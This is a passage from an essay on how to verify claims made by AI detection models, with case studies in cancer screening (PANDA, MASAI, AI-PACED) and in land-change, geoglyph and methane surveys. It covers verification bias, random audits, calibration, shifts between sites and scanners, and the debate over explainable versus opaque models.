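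Unlike the breast-screening marks in the Italian study, PANDA's help clearly improved the readers' discrimination, raising d′ from about 1.6 to 2.4. But PANDA's own d′ was about 3.4, so the readers would have done even better by copying its answers. They received the outline and the probabilities together, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the outline helped them see the tumours or they agreed with PANDA because of the probabilities.

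Pathology had confirmed every lesion in that test, and lesions confirmed this way tend to be more dangerous. The researchers then ran PANDA on past scans from 16,420 consecutive patients at one hospital. For these scans, the reference standard was mostly the diagnosis doctors had reached in ordinary care, by the end of the first visit or later. PANDA found 95.5% of the 44 ductal adenocarcinomas, and 56% of its claims of that cancer were right.

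Ordinary care leaves many diagnoses unconfirmed by tissue. Across this group and a second one of 4,110 patients, 94 of the 97 people with chronic pancreatitis had never had tissue examined, nor had 22 of the 27 with a type of cyst that can turn into cancer. PANDA also flagged 26 lesions in the larger group that doctors had missed at first, eight of which later care had already revealed. The researchers invited the other patients for an MRI, but because of the pandemic only one came. Surgeons removed a 1.5 cm tumour from that patient, and pathology confirmed it as a neuroendocrine tumour, a rarer and usually slower-growing kind.

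Specialists reviewed the 156 people whom PANDA had apparently flagged by mistake and decided that 80 did have some disease in or near the pancreas. Excluding those 80 in an adjusted analysis raised specificity from 99.0% to 99.5%. The adjustment is reasonable, but reviewing false alarms can only raise the measured specificity. A similar review of the thousands of unflagged scans might have uncovered lesions that PANDA missed.

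An upgraded version, PANDA Plus, reached an adjusted specificity of 99.9%. Cao and colleagues calculate that if 13 in 100,000 adults have the cancer, such a model would correctly flag 11 of them and falsely flag 100 other people, so about one flag in ten would be right.

Since November 2024, a hospital in Ningbo, China, has run PANDA on scans that doctors order for other reasons. Wang, in *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*, reports that it raised about 1,400 alerts in the first 180,000 scans. Doctors decided that about 300 of these needed follow-up, and roughly two dozen people turned out to have cancer. Each of those diagnoses confirmed a claim about a particular patient. Doctors dismissed the other 1,100 or so alerts mainly by looking at the scans, so those claims had no comparable check. Visual review may be good enough for PANDA, which mostly detects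 lesions that a specialist can see at least faintly. One American surgeon told Wang that some tumours in the 2023 study should have been "super obvious" to well-trained radiologists. If a model detected occult cancers, which specialists cannot see on a scan, the same review would dismiss many of the claims that most needed a biopsy.

夏 (2026) reports in *AI医生的“全科时代”来了* that by August 2026 the Ningbo totals had reached more than 240,000 scans and 84 cancers, 43 of them early. These figures would mean that the last 60,000 scans found cancers at more than seven times the earlier rate, so the two counts probably don't cover the same cases. Neither count includes the cancers that PANDA missed, so neither can be used to calculate its sensitivity.

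夏 also reports a trial in Shanghai in which 90% of patients in the screening group were alive after one year, compared with 49% in the control group. If survival was counted from diagnosis, part of that gap could come from *lead time*. Suppose a patient would have been diagnosed from symptoms in January and died in October, nine months later. If a model finds the cancer 16 months sooner and treatment doesn't prolong the patient's life, the patient dies on the same day, but 25 months after diagnosis. To rule this out, researchers have to assign people to screening at random and count deaths in both groups from the day of assignment.

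*Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a 2026 review, found no study showing that using AI to read scans leads to earlier-stage diagnosis of pancreatic cancer or longer survival. Larger trials are under way. MedPath's *Research of the Application of Pancreatic Cancer Screening Artificial Intelligence Model* describes one that randomly assigns radiologists to work with or without PANDA Plus, and its BiotechHunter listing gives a target of one million participants.

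### MASAI and the cancers that may not have mattered

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 53,043 women to breast screening with AI and 52,872 to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists should read each examination and helped them detect cancers. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that this cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

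The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, the ones that appear between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. An interval cancer needs no second look at the mammogram, and doctors diagnose it whether or not the software marked anything. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results:

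| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the first row as a 12% reduction. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the reduction could easily be chance. The trial set out to show that AI was not more than 20% worse, and it did. The difference in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031).

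Researchers can also use these rates to look for *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. A biopsy can't reveal overdiagnosis, because the cells are cancerous. The perceptual claim "there is a cancer here" is true, but the assumption that finding it will help the woman is false. Nobody can identify an individual overdiagnosed woman either, because she receives treatment and nobody can know what would have happened without it.

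Comparing whole groups gives a hint. The published rates imply the following approximate counts:

| Cancers | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |

Because the women were assigned to groups at random, about the same number in each group should have had cancer. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. That leaves 65 extra cancers, more than chance would usually produce. Some would probably have surfaced after the two years were up, and finding those early may have helped, but others might never have surfaced. If screening with AI merely finds cancers sooner, the control group should catch up in later rounds; any excess that persists is overdiagnosis.

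Overdiagnosis also inflates the sensitivity figures, because a harmless cancer found at screening counts as a correct detection. If 40 of the 338 were harmless, the sensitivity for harmful cancers would be 298/380, or 78%.

A biopsy that finds cancer at a spot the software marked confirms that particular mark. MASAI tested a way of organising screening in which software and radiologists work together, and its interval-cancer rate shows that using software to choose which mammograms get a second reader didn't lead to many more missed cancers. The rate can't confirm any particular mark. Nor can it show that the software was wrong about a woman who later had an interval cancer, since her tumour may have started after the mammogram.

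### AI-PACED

No comparable trial exists for occult pancreatic cancer, but the REDMOD group has started a small one called AI-PACED (Artificial Intelligence for Pancreatic Cancer Early Detection). It is recruiting 100 people aged 50 to 85 who developed diabetes within the past 180 days and whose age, weight change and blood sugar give them a high score on the ENDPAC scale. New diabetes at that age can be an early sign of pancreatic cancer.

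ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Screening Program to Improve the Early Detection of Sporadic Pancreatic Cancer* describes a trial with three groups. One group has contrast CT scans and blood tests at the start, after 6 months and after 12 months. Another has only the blood tests. For the third, researchers only follow medical records, which they do for all three groups for up to 36 months.

The follow-up is well suited to avoiding verification bias because the researchers look for a later diagnosis in everyone, flagged or not. The radiologists who interpret the scans are from outside the study team and don't know the study's objectives. However, the groups are not randomized, so people who agree to three scans may differ from those who don't.

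Mayo Clinic has announced that the trial will assess early detection, false positives and clinical outcomes. But according to Syfrah (2026), a website that reproduces registry entries, the four primary outcomes are only the shares of people who agree to join, complete their scans, complete their blood tests, and have a known outcome at the end. Early-stage diagnoses and the AI's findings are secondary outcomes.

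That choice is sensible for a trial of this size. *Determining the feasibility of calculating pancreatic cancer risk scores* cites four studies in which 2.0% to 3.6% of people with such a score developed pancreatic cancer within three years, so we can expect two to four cancers across AI-PACED's three groups. *New-Onset Diabetes as a Red Flag for Pancreatic Cancer* gives a figure below 1%, which would mean one at most. *Metabolic Syndrome and Pancreatic Cancer* reports that a similar study, PANDOME, found one early cancer among 109 participants.

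If REDMOD flags a normal-looking scan in the CT group and a tumour appears a year later, doctors will know that the flag was followed by cancer, and later scans may show where it grew. But even if three such people develop cancer and REDMOD flags all three, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 37%. Measuring a sensitivity of around 73% to within 10 percentage points requires about 76 cancers, which at a risk of 2.6% means scanning nearly 3,000 people and following them for three years. Mayo Clinic's *AI applied to prediagnostic CTs may help diagnose pancreatic cancer* describes a trial large enough to do this, the Early Detection Initiative, which is testing CT screening for pancreatic cancer in 12,500 people.

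## Confirming claims by field survey

Unlike a box on a CT scan, a coordinate on a satellite image identifies a place that someone can visit. If a model finds a buried wall in a laser scan of a forested hillside, a person who cannot interpret the scan can follow the coordinates with a satellite-navigation receiver and look for stones.

The visitor still has to recognise a wall, but that is usually easier than recognising its trace in the data. The coordinate also has to be accurate. With an error of up to 10 metres, the visitor has about 300 square metres to search. With an error of up to 50 metres, the area is 25 times as large, and a faint object becomes easy to miss.

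### Visiting unflagged land as well

A single field visit checks only one claim, so surveyors need a sample to judge all of a model's claims, including the implied claim that there is nothing to flag elsewhere on the map. *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013) sets out the standard method. Its central rule is that every place in the region must have a known, nonzero chance of selection, so surveyors can't sample only the places that are easy to reach. The usual design divides the region into what the model flagged and what it didn't, then picks random points in each part, with extra points in the rarer one.

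Suppose a model searches 1,000,000 hectares for recently cleared forest. It flags 10,000 hectares and leaves 990,000 unflagged. Surveyors visit 100 random points in each part and find clearings at 80 of the flagged points and 1 of the unflagged ones. For each part,

cleared area = area of the part × share of visited points that are cleared

This gives 10,000 × 80/100 = 8,000 hectares in the flagged part and 990,000 × 1/100 = 9,900 hectares in the other, or 17,900 in total. An *error matrix* sets out the result:

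| Hectares | Cleared | Not cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Unflagged | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 17,900 | 982,100 | 1,000,000 |

The matrix has to be in hectares because the points don't represent equal areas. Each flagged point stands for 100 hectares and each unflagged point for 9,900. Someone who simply counted points would note that the model had flagged 80 of the 81 clearings and conclude that its sensitivity was 99%. By area it is 8,000/17,900, or 45%. (Map-makers call this *producer's accuracy*. The share of flagged land that is truly cleared, here 80%, is *user's accuracy*.)

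Overall accuracy is not a useful measure because the model classifies 98.8% of the land correctly, and a map that flagged nothing would be correct for 98.2%.

The estimate is uncertain mainly because the survey found only one clearing in the unflagged part. With 1 hit in 100 visits, the true share could be between about 0.025% and 5.4% (a 95% interval), which means between 250 and 54,000 hectares of missed clearings. The model's sensitivity could therefore be anything from 13% to 97%. The usual formula for a margin of error is unreliable with so few hits and gives 17,900 ± 19,400 hectares, a range that includes negative areas.

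If the surveyors had visited only flagged land, they would have found the same 80 clearings in 100 visits whether the model had missed 250 hectares or 54,000. This verification bias is easier to avoid here than with biopsies, because surveyors can visit randomly chosen unflagged land without harming anyone.

Olofsson and colleagues give a hypothetical example with more visits. A map shows 18,000 hectares of deforestation, but the estimate from about 640 sample points is 21,158 hectares, give or take 6,158. The map wrongly labels 2,160 of its 18,000 hectares as deforestation and misses about 5,300 hectares elsewhere. Even with this many points, the estimate of the missed area depends on only about three of them, because each point in the stable classes represents nearly 1,800 hectares.

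### The price of finding what the model missed

More visits narrow the range slowly. In the example with 990,000 unflagged hectares, measuring the missed area to within half of its value would take about 1,500 visits to unflagged land, and surveyors would find no clearing on roughly 1,485 of them. If they only want to show that less than 1% of the unflagged land is cleared, 300 visits would be enough, provided they find no cleared land on any of them.

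Surveyors can often guess where a model's misses are. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025) recommends marking off a separate zone where misses are likely, a technique from *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates* (Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues, 2020). For clearings, that could be the land bordering the flagged areas. Suppose the zone covers 40,000 hectares and contains 8,000 of the 9,900 hectares of clearings the model missed. A hundred visits there would find about 20 clearings, which puts the missed area in the zone between roughly 5,100 and 11,700 hectares. But if 100 visits to the remaining 950,000 hectares found no clearings, there could still be up to 28,000 hectares of them.

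Surveyors can travel less by visiting points in clusters, but neighbouring points tend to be alike. Olofsson and colleagues cite a European study in which a block 10 kilometres square gave no more information than 25 scattered points. Several teams have also tested maps against an existing survey, the European Union's land survey LUCAS, which recorded more than 1.3 million observations at over 650,000 locations between 2006 and 2018. Even so, Tyukavina and colleagues advise setting aside at least 30% of a mapping project's budget for checking accuracy.

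Because of that cost, many "ground truth" labels come from people who looked at images instead of visiting the site. Both sets of guidelines allow a person's reading of an image to serve as the reference standard, even if the model used the same image, provided that the reading is more accurate than the map. This works for a lake or a wheat field, but not for the claims that most need a visit, where people can't see in the image what the model has detected.

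*Unstructured satellite survey detects up to 20% of archaeological sites* (Snyder and Haas, 2024) measured how many sites people miss when they search satellite images. Twelve people searched images of 197 square kilometres of southern Peru where earlier teams, on foot, had recorded 546 sites. The average participant found 9.3% of them, and the most experienced found up to about 20%. If a reading of these images were the reference standard, a model that found every site would have 80% or more of them counted as false alarms.

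### The Nazca geoglyphs

The Nazca desert in Peru has hundreds of *geoglyphs*, large pictures that ancient people made on the ground. Archaeologists took nearly a century to find 430 that show figures such as people and animals. Sakai, Sakurai and colleagues (2024), in *AI-accelerated Nazca survey nearly doubles the number of known figurative geoglyphs*, report 303 more from six months of fieldwork guided by an AI system. Most of the new ones were small relief-type figures, which are much harder to make out than the famous giant line drawings.

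The model searched aerial photographs of the whole region. It flagged 47,410 places, according to heise online's *AI-assisted survey discovers hundreds of new Nazca geoglyphs*. National Geographic's *How hundreds of mysterious Nasca lines have been uncovered* describes how archaeologists then screened these places and kept 1,309. The field survey, on foot and with drones, came after this screening.

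It would be easy to conclude that 303 of 1,309 candidates, or 23%, were real. That is wrong in two ways. The Jerusalem Post reports that the team had studied only 26% of the proposed areas. If this refers to the 1,309 candidates, the team visited about 340 of them, which fits the "nearly 1000" still awaiting inspection in Kowatek's *AI discovers hundreds of ancient Nazca drawings in Peruvian desert*. The 303 finds also include many that were not on the list:

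| How the team came to the geoglyph | Number |
|---|---|
| The model had suggested it individually | 178 |
| It belonged to a group that the model had highlighted | 66 |
| Other finds | 59 |

The figure of 178 comes from Good News Network and the figure of 66 from Kowatek. The 59 are the remainder. About 178 of the 340 visited candidates, roughly half, were real, which is an impressive rate for pictures this faint. Once a field survey confirms a picture, the claim that it is real no longer depends on the model.

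The rate may not hold for the rest of the list, because the team started with the more promising locations. The Japan Times reports that follow-up field surveys in 2023 and 2024 found another 248 geoglyphs at sites selected with AI, and Sakai told Andina, in *Peru's Nasca Lines*, that more than 600 candidates remained. Dividing the 248 by the number of candidates visited would not give the success rate, because two-fifths of the finds in the first survey were not individually on the list.

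The 59 other finds show that the model missed some geoglyphs, but they are weak evidence of how many it missed in the open desert, because the team made them while working around places the model had flagged. Karsten Lambers, of Leiden University, expects the technology to find the more visible geoglyphs first and leave the difficult ones, according to Kowatek. Surveying random plots across the unflagged desert would test this.

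The screening is a second source of possible misses. Archaeologists discarded about 46,000 of the model's suggestions, or 97%, before any visit. Most were surely wrong, because nobody could expect 47,000 geoglyphs. But if the model had detected some figures too eroded for an archaeologist to see in a photograph, the archaeologists would have discarded them at this step. Visiting 300 of the discarded places at random would be a cheap test. If all 300 were empty, surveyors could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the discarded places contained a geoglyph. That would still allow for up to about 460 geoglyphs, more than the first survey found.

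### Releasing gas on purpose

A surveyor who drives to a methane plume a week after the satellite saw it will probably find clean air, which could mean either that the leak stopped or that the satellite was wrong. The controlled releases described earlier avoid this problem because engineers meter the gas, so they know the exact rate and time of each release. In a blind test, the engineers withhold this information until the analysts submit their answers. They also leave the gas off during some passes so that analysts can't do well by always answering "yes".

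In the releases that Mateo-Garcia and colleagues used, detection depended on the size of the leak, so a user can learn from the results, but not from expert labels, how large a leak has to be before a failure to detect one is meaningful evidence that it isn't there. The weakness is the small number of releases. Catching 5 of the 13 smaller ones is compatible with a true detection rate from 14% to 68%, and a detector that raised false alarms on 39% of empty images would still have about a 5% chance of passing all six gas-free images, as this one did.

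Gas is also easier to detect at a release site than at most other places. Analysts generally know where to look, and the people who choose the site have reason to prefer open ground and clear skies. A detector that does well there could still give wrong results over a bright roof or unusual soil near a real oil field. To test for such errors, surveyors could visit randomly chosen facilities, both flagged and unflagged, with a gas sensor as soon as possible after the satellite pass.

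### Roofs and walls in damage maps

After an earthquake, a model can mark damaged buildings on aerial images within hours, while inspectors need weeks to go door to door. But the images mostly show roofs, so they can miss damage that inspectors could see, such as cracked columns or a collapsed ground floor under an intact roof.

Suppose 1,000 buildings in a town are unsafe, and 600 of them have visible roof damage. A model marks 540 of those 600 and none of the other 400. The model's sensitivity is 90% when measured against people's reading of the same images, but 54% when measured against inspection on the ground.

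Inspections after a disaster are rarely a random sample. Inspectors tend to go first where residents ask for help or where the map already shows damage. They may reach a building after an aftershock has damaged it further or after the owner has repaired it. A fair comparison therefore needs a random selection of buildings, both those marked as damaged and those not marked, and a record of when each inspection took place.

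### When the surveyor is wrong

In the example of the cleared forest, the whole estimate of 9,900 hectares of missed clearings came from one point in 100. If surveyors mistake natural gaps for clearings at 1% of uncleared points, they will report about one false clearing per 100 visits, so the estimate could be the result of one person's mistake. Sending a second team to check that one point would cost little.

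Tyukavina and colleagues describe a more general case, which Giles Foody worked out in 2010. A feature covers 20% of a region, a map is right about 90% of places, and the reference data are right about 95%, with independent errors. Take 1,000 places, 200 of which have the feature:

- The surveyors report it at 190 of the 200, and wrongly at 40 of the other 800, which makes 230.
- The map flags 171 of the 190 and 4 of the 40, which makes 175.
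- The map's sensitivity therefore appears to be 175/230, or 76%, when it is really 90%.

Although the surveyors were more accurate than the map, their errors made it look much less accurate than it was. The distortion is extreme for rare features. If a feature covers 0.5% of the land and surveyors are right 80% of the time, they will report it on 20.3% of the land, about 40 times its true area.

Error rates can be high in practice. Tyukavina and colleagues cite studies in which experts reading images disagreed on about 30% of cases, and another in which agreement ranged from 94% for water to 46% for disturbed land. These readings were made at a desk. Someone visiting the site should be better at telling a lake from a field, but may still find slight disturbance hard to recognise.

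Errors that the surveyors share with the map instead make it look better than it is. One cause is telling the surveyors what the map claims before they look. In a simulation that Tyukavina and colleagues describe, researchers built reference data that shared half of their errors with one of several maps. Each time, that map appeared to be the best, although the maps' true accuracies differed by as much as 13%. A surveyor should therefore receive a list of coordinates that mixes flagged and unflagged points, without labels.

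When the reference standard is biased, collecting more data makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. Tyukavina and colleagues report that 100 points labelled with 99% accuracy gave a better estimate of a map's overall accuracy than 10,000 points labelled with 95% accuracy.

Position errors cause similar problems. In another simulated case, a map was correct for 93% of places, but the reference points could be off by one pixel. This error alone lowered the map's measured accuracy by 7.6%, mostly because a point near the edge of a field can end up in the next field.

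### When the evidence has changed, or nobody can reach it

The land can change before the visit. If loggers clear 1% of the standing forest in the months after the satellite image, visitors will find about one new clearing per 100 unflagged points and wrongly count it as one the model missed. Olofsson and colleagues therefore require the reference data to cover the same period as the map. They note that a field visit can be a poor way to date a sudden change, and that archived satellite images may do it better. When a surveyor finds the trees gone, an archived image from the same week as the original shows whether they were still standing then.

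Surveyors cannot reach some points because of cliffs, armed groups or owners who refuse entry. Replacing these with points near a road would break the rule that every place must have a chance of selection. Suppose 15 of the 100 unflagged points are unreachable. The survey then describes only about 840,000 of the 990,000 hectares, and it should report the other 150,000 as unchecked. Drones can shrink that area, but using them means relying on pictures again, though much sharper ones.

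Field visits are least effective for testing claims about things that have disappeared. Many ancient sites in Mesopotamia are no longer visible on the surface, but some appear in photographs taken by CORONA, an American spy satellite programme of the 1960s and early 1970s. *AI-ming backwards* describes a model that searches both CORONA and modern images for such sites. In a test with only 20 cases, it found 7 of 8 sites, while a version using only modern images found 4 of 8. Once archaeologists had approved the model's predictions, the researchers used them to add places to a field survey.

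Finding only a ploughed field at one of these places doesn't refute the claim that a site once stood there. Suppose the claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that visitors find surface traces, such as broken pottery, at 40% of real vanished sites and nowhere else. Finding pottery would then confirm the claim, but finding none would lower its chance only to 37.5%. Digging would be a stronger test, because the coordinate shows where to put the trench, and a targeted trench is more likely to find remains than one placed at random.

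## Relying on a track record for claims that are never checked

Biopsies and field visits are too expensive to use for checking most claims. In Ningbo, PANDA read about 180,000 scans, and doctors followed up about 300 of them. When radiologists can't see the finding themselves, the main reason to believe the model about the remaining scans is that it was usually right when somebody checked.

Checking a random sample of a model's claims gives an estimate of how many of the unchecked ones are true, just as an opinion poll estimates the views of people it didn't survey. Suppose a model makes 10,000 claims in a year. The hospital picks 300 at random, and biopsies or follow-up show that 285 of them were true. Any one of the other 9,700 then has about a 95% chance of being true, even if nobody can read its cited region. This works only because the 300 were picked at random. If doctors checked only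 the model's most confident claims, verification bias would make the record look too good.

A random sample also describes only the claims it was drawn from. Applying the 95% to next year's claims or another hospital's requires assuming that the patients, scanners, software and mix of cases are similar. More sampling from the first year can't show that they are.

In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) audited ARDA, a Google program that looks for eye damage from diabetes, using 4,537 patients drawn at random from more than 600,000. For severe disease, the program's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. The researchers put the rate of clinically important misses at 0%, because the program had graded the severe cases it missed as moderate.

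### What 300 clean checks allow

Finding no errors in a sample doesn't mean that there are none in the rest. If a share p of all claims are wrong, the chance that n random checks all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact form for small trials in which no patient has a particular side effect.

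If 300 checks find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean nearly 100 false claims among the 9,700 that nobody checked. A single error in the 300 raises that upper bound to 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 checks that find no errors, which for an occult cancer means thousands of biopsies or years of follow-up.

The n has to count only cases where the error could have occurred. For ARDA's 0%, that is the number of patients in the sample who had severe disease, not all 4,537. If 150 had it, the rate of important misses could still be 2%. The checks also have to be good at finding errors. If follow-up overlooks half of them, the error rate could still be 2% after 300 checks that found none.

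### A failing group inside a clean record

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 claims come from scans taken with an unusual setting, and the model gets 30 of those wrong and everything else right. Its overall error rate is 0.3%, and an audit of 300 random claims has a 41% chance of finding no errors.

That audit will include about three claims from the unusual scans. The bound applies to subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, but three clean checks allow an error rate of up to 63%, by the exact formula needed for so few checks. Lowering the bound for this group to 1% takes 300 checks within it, and an ordinary random audit would need about 30,000 checks to include that many. If the auditors know that the group exists, they can sample it separately and do only the 300.

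Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. It caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist had labelled as subtle. Those 38 made up 6% of the fractures but about a third of the misses.

The radiologist could label a fracture as subtle because he could see it. Nobody can sort occult cancers by appearance, so auditors have to rely on what the hospital records about each scan, such as the patient's age and the make of scanner. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that the groups in which medical models fail don't always match the information developers have.

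Clustering cases by the model's internal measurements picked out the chest drains but worked less well for X-rays of limbs and joints. Patients with metal hardware made up 29% of the limb and joint cluster with many errors and 26% of the one with few, so the clusters gave little hint that hardware mattered. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes a network to ignore irrelevant differences between images, so differences in how hospitals took them may hardly show in the measurements used for clustering.

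### Claims stated as probabilities

A model like REDMOD can't have a track record without errors. In the earlier example, only 3.8% of its flags were correct, so the useful claim is that a flagged person has about a 4% chance of cancer. Testing that claim requires many outcomes, because a single outcome can't prove it true or false.

A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often its claims prove true. To test this, an auditor groups the claims by stated probability and counts the true ones in each group. If the model is calibrated, about 160 of 200 claims stated at 80% should be true, though the count would usually vary by chance between 149 and 171. If only 130 are true, the model is overconfident, and users should treat its "80%" as roughly 65%. The auditor needs the stated probabilities and the outcomes, but doesn't have to look at any images.

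Checking low probabilities takes far more outcomes. Among 100 people flagged at 4%, an auditor expects four cancers if the estimate is right and two if the true risk is 2%, which are too close to tell apart. With 1,000 people, the expected numbers are 40 and 20, which are usually far enough apart.

A model can be well calibrated without being informative. If 1% of people have a cancer, a model that gives everyone a 1% risk is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish people who have the cancer from people who don't. A model's AUC therefore also matters.

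Like an error rate, calibration can hold overall but fail within groups. Suppose one hospital supplies three-quarters of the claims stated at 80% confidence and another supplies the rest. If 90% of the first hospital's claims are true and 50% of the second's are, the average is still 80%. Calibration can also fail when the disease becomes rarer. A label of "36%" would have been accurate for REDMOD's flags in its test set, but it would be nearly ten times too high where 1% of people have the cancer.

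### New scanners, hospitals and versions

A recent study of breast screening suggests that a system's track record on past cases may not hold for new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The system found 54.1% of the cancers, while the first radiologist to read each mammogram found 43.7%. The system's specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that the system's threshold for flagging a mammogram needed resetting.

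*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* compared one program's results on three makes of mammography machine. Setting a separate threshold for each machine cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. Even then, the program sent at least twice as many cases for discussion as the existing procedure, and it performed worse overall than two radiologists who discuss doubtful cases.

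In the bell-curve model, if the threshold flags 5% of healthy women, a new machine that raises everyone's score by 0.3 standard deviations increases false alarms to about 9%. The scores still separate cancers from healthy cases as well as before, so a new threshold fixes the problem. If the new machine instead blurs the signs of cancer, d′ (the separation between the two groups' scores) falls, and changing the threshold cannot restore it. Healthy scans are common enough to reveal the first problem within days, but detecting the second requires confirmed cancers.

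Clinic conditions can also make images unusable. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, cites a clinic study in Thailand where a model that had outperformed eye specialists during development couldn't grade many retinal photographs because of poor lighting. One program's record is also weak evidence about its competitors. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested several programs for diabetic eye disease in India and found sensitivities from 59.7% to 97.7% and specificities from 14% to 96%.

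The model also changes. Companies regularly update commercial mammography software, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes. Updates are usually meant to improve accuracy, but outcomes recorded before an update describe the old version. If confirming a claim takes three years of follow-up, a hospital may never have a complete record for the version it is using.

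A continuing random audit can detect a decline in accuracy if outcomes are known soon after the claims are made. Suppose a hospital checks 50 claims a month and investigates whenever it finds three or more errors. At an error rate of 1%, it would investigate in about 1 month in 70. If a new scanner raised the rate to 5%, the hospital would investigate in nearly half of all months. If outcomes took three years to learn, each investigation would start three years later.

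In the meantime, the hospital can watch the share of scans that the model flags, which it can do without knowing outcomes. A jump from 19% to 30% after a change of scanner would be a clear warning. A steady share is much weaker evidence that the model still works, since it could be flagging the same number of people but the wrong ones. Software that looks for unusual images can also miss problems. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* reports that subtle differences in how hospitals take images can lower accuracy without triggering such software.

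### Whether a good record is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors can justify using a model by its tested results, without an explanation of each case. Grote describes this position as holding AI to the same standard as other medical treatments, preferably with randomized trials. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have also been misled by convincing explanations, as when surgeons removed as much breast tissue as possible because of a theory about recurrence that trials later refuted.

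Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam criticised case-level explanations in 2021. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), they accepted that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but thought that users too often can't tell whether an explanation for an individual patient makes sense and fall back on intuition. A box around normal-looking tissue is a clear example of an explanation that users would struggle to judge.

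The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin opposes relying on opaque models, but she is also skeptical of pointers to evidence. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog. One marks the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical. Knowing which part of an image a network uses doesn't reveal how the network uses it. Rudin and those who would rely on opaque models therefore largely agree that marking a region of an image can't justify a claim, but they disagree about what should justify it.

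Rudin's answer is to use a model whose reasoning people can follow from start to finish. She proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well. Her example is a set of three short rules about age, sex and past offences that predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system with more than 130 inputs. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) discusses a version of the ban in which users of opaque models must prove that no comparable interpretable one exists, and predicts that this would rule out opaque models for nearly all such decisions.

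Her best argument against trusting a record is that a model can be accurate for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. She cites a network that responded to the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which indicated the type of machine. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the word could predict illness well wherever that was the practice. Outcome checks at the same hospital would keep confirming the network's claims. Someone who could see that the network was using the word would know that its record might not hold at another hospital.

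A pointer could have exposed that fault, because anyone can read a printed word with a box around it, but it wouldn't help if the fault lay in the texture of a normal-looking pancreas. An interpretable model might still help a little. If REDMOD were a simple points score based on five texture measurements, a radiologist couldn't say whether a high value should mean cancer. But an engineer could scan the same test object on two machines and see whether any of the measurements changed. A change would give an early warning that the track record no longer applied, without anyone having to see a tumour.

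London would reply that a simpler model can lead to more deaths if it is less accurate. REDMOD gives a rough idea of how large the loss could be. Without the filtered layers, its measurements would be closer to what a radiologist sees, but its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Under the bell-curve model, with false alarms at 10%, it would then find roughly 35 of every 100 cancers instead of 50. Rudin denies that such a trade-off is inevitable and says she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed an opaque model. She also says that an interpretable model might find the same hidden patterns if researchers are skilled enough to build one, but this has not yet been shown for occult cancers.

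Grote argues against London that results from drug trials carry over to new hospitals better than results for AI do. A model that works at one hospital can fail at another in the same city. The natural reply is to retest the model there, and a heat map can't replace that test, as Grote largely accepts. But retesting takes time, and patients at the new hospital may depend on the model before the results are in.

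Cinà and colleagues think developers don't have to choose between testing a model thoroughly and making it explainable. They suggest that explanations could weed out medically implausible models before an expensive trial. However, they concede that explanations are harder to interpret for images. A doctor knows what a high glucose value means, but when software highlights part of an image, the doctor can't be sure that the model is recognising the same thing the doctor sees there. When nobody can interpret the highlighted region, the argument for relying on tested performance seems stronger to me, provided that testing continues after each change of site, scanner or software.

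### What a pointer adds to the record

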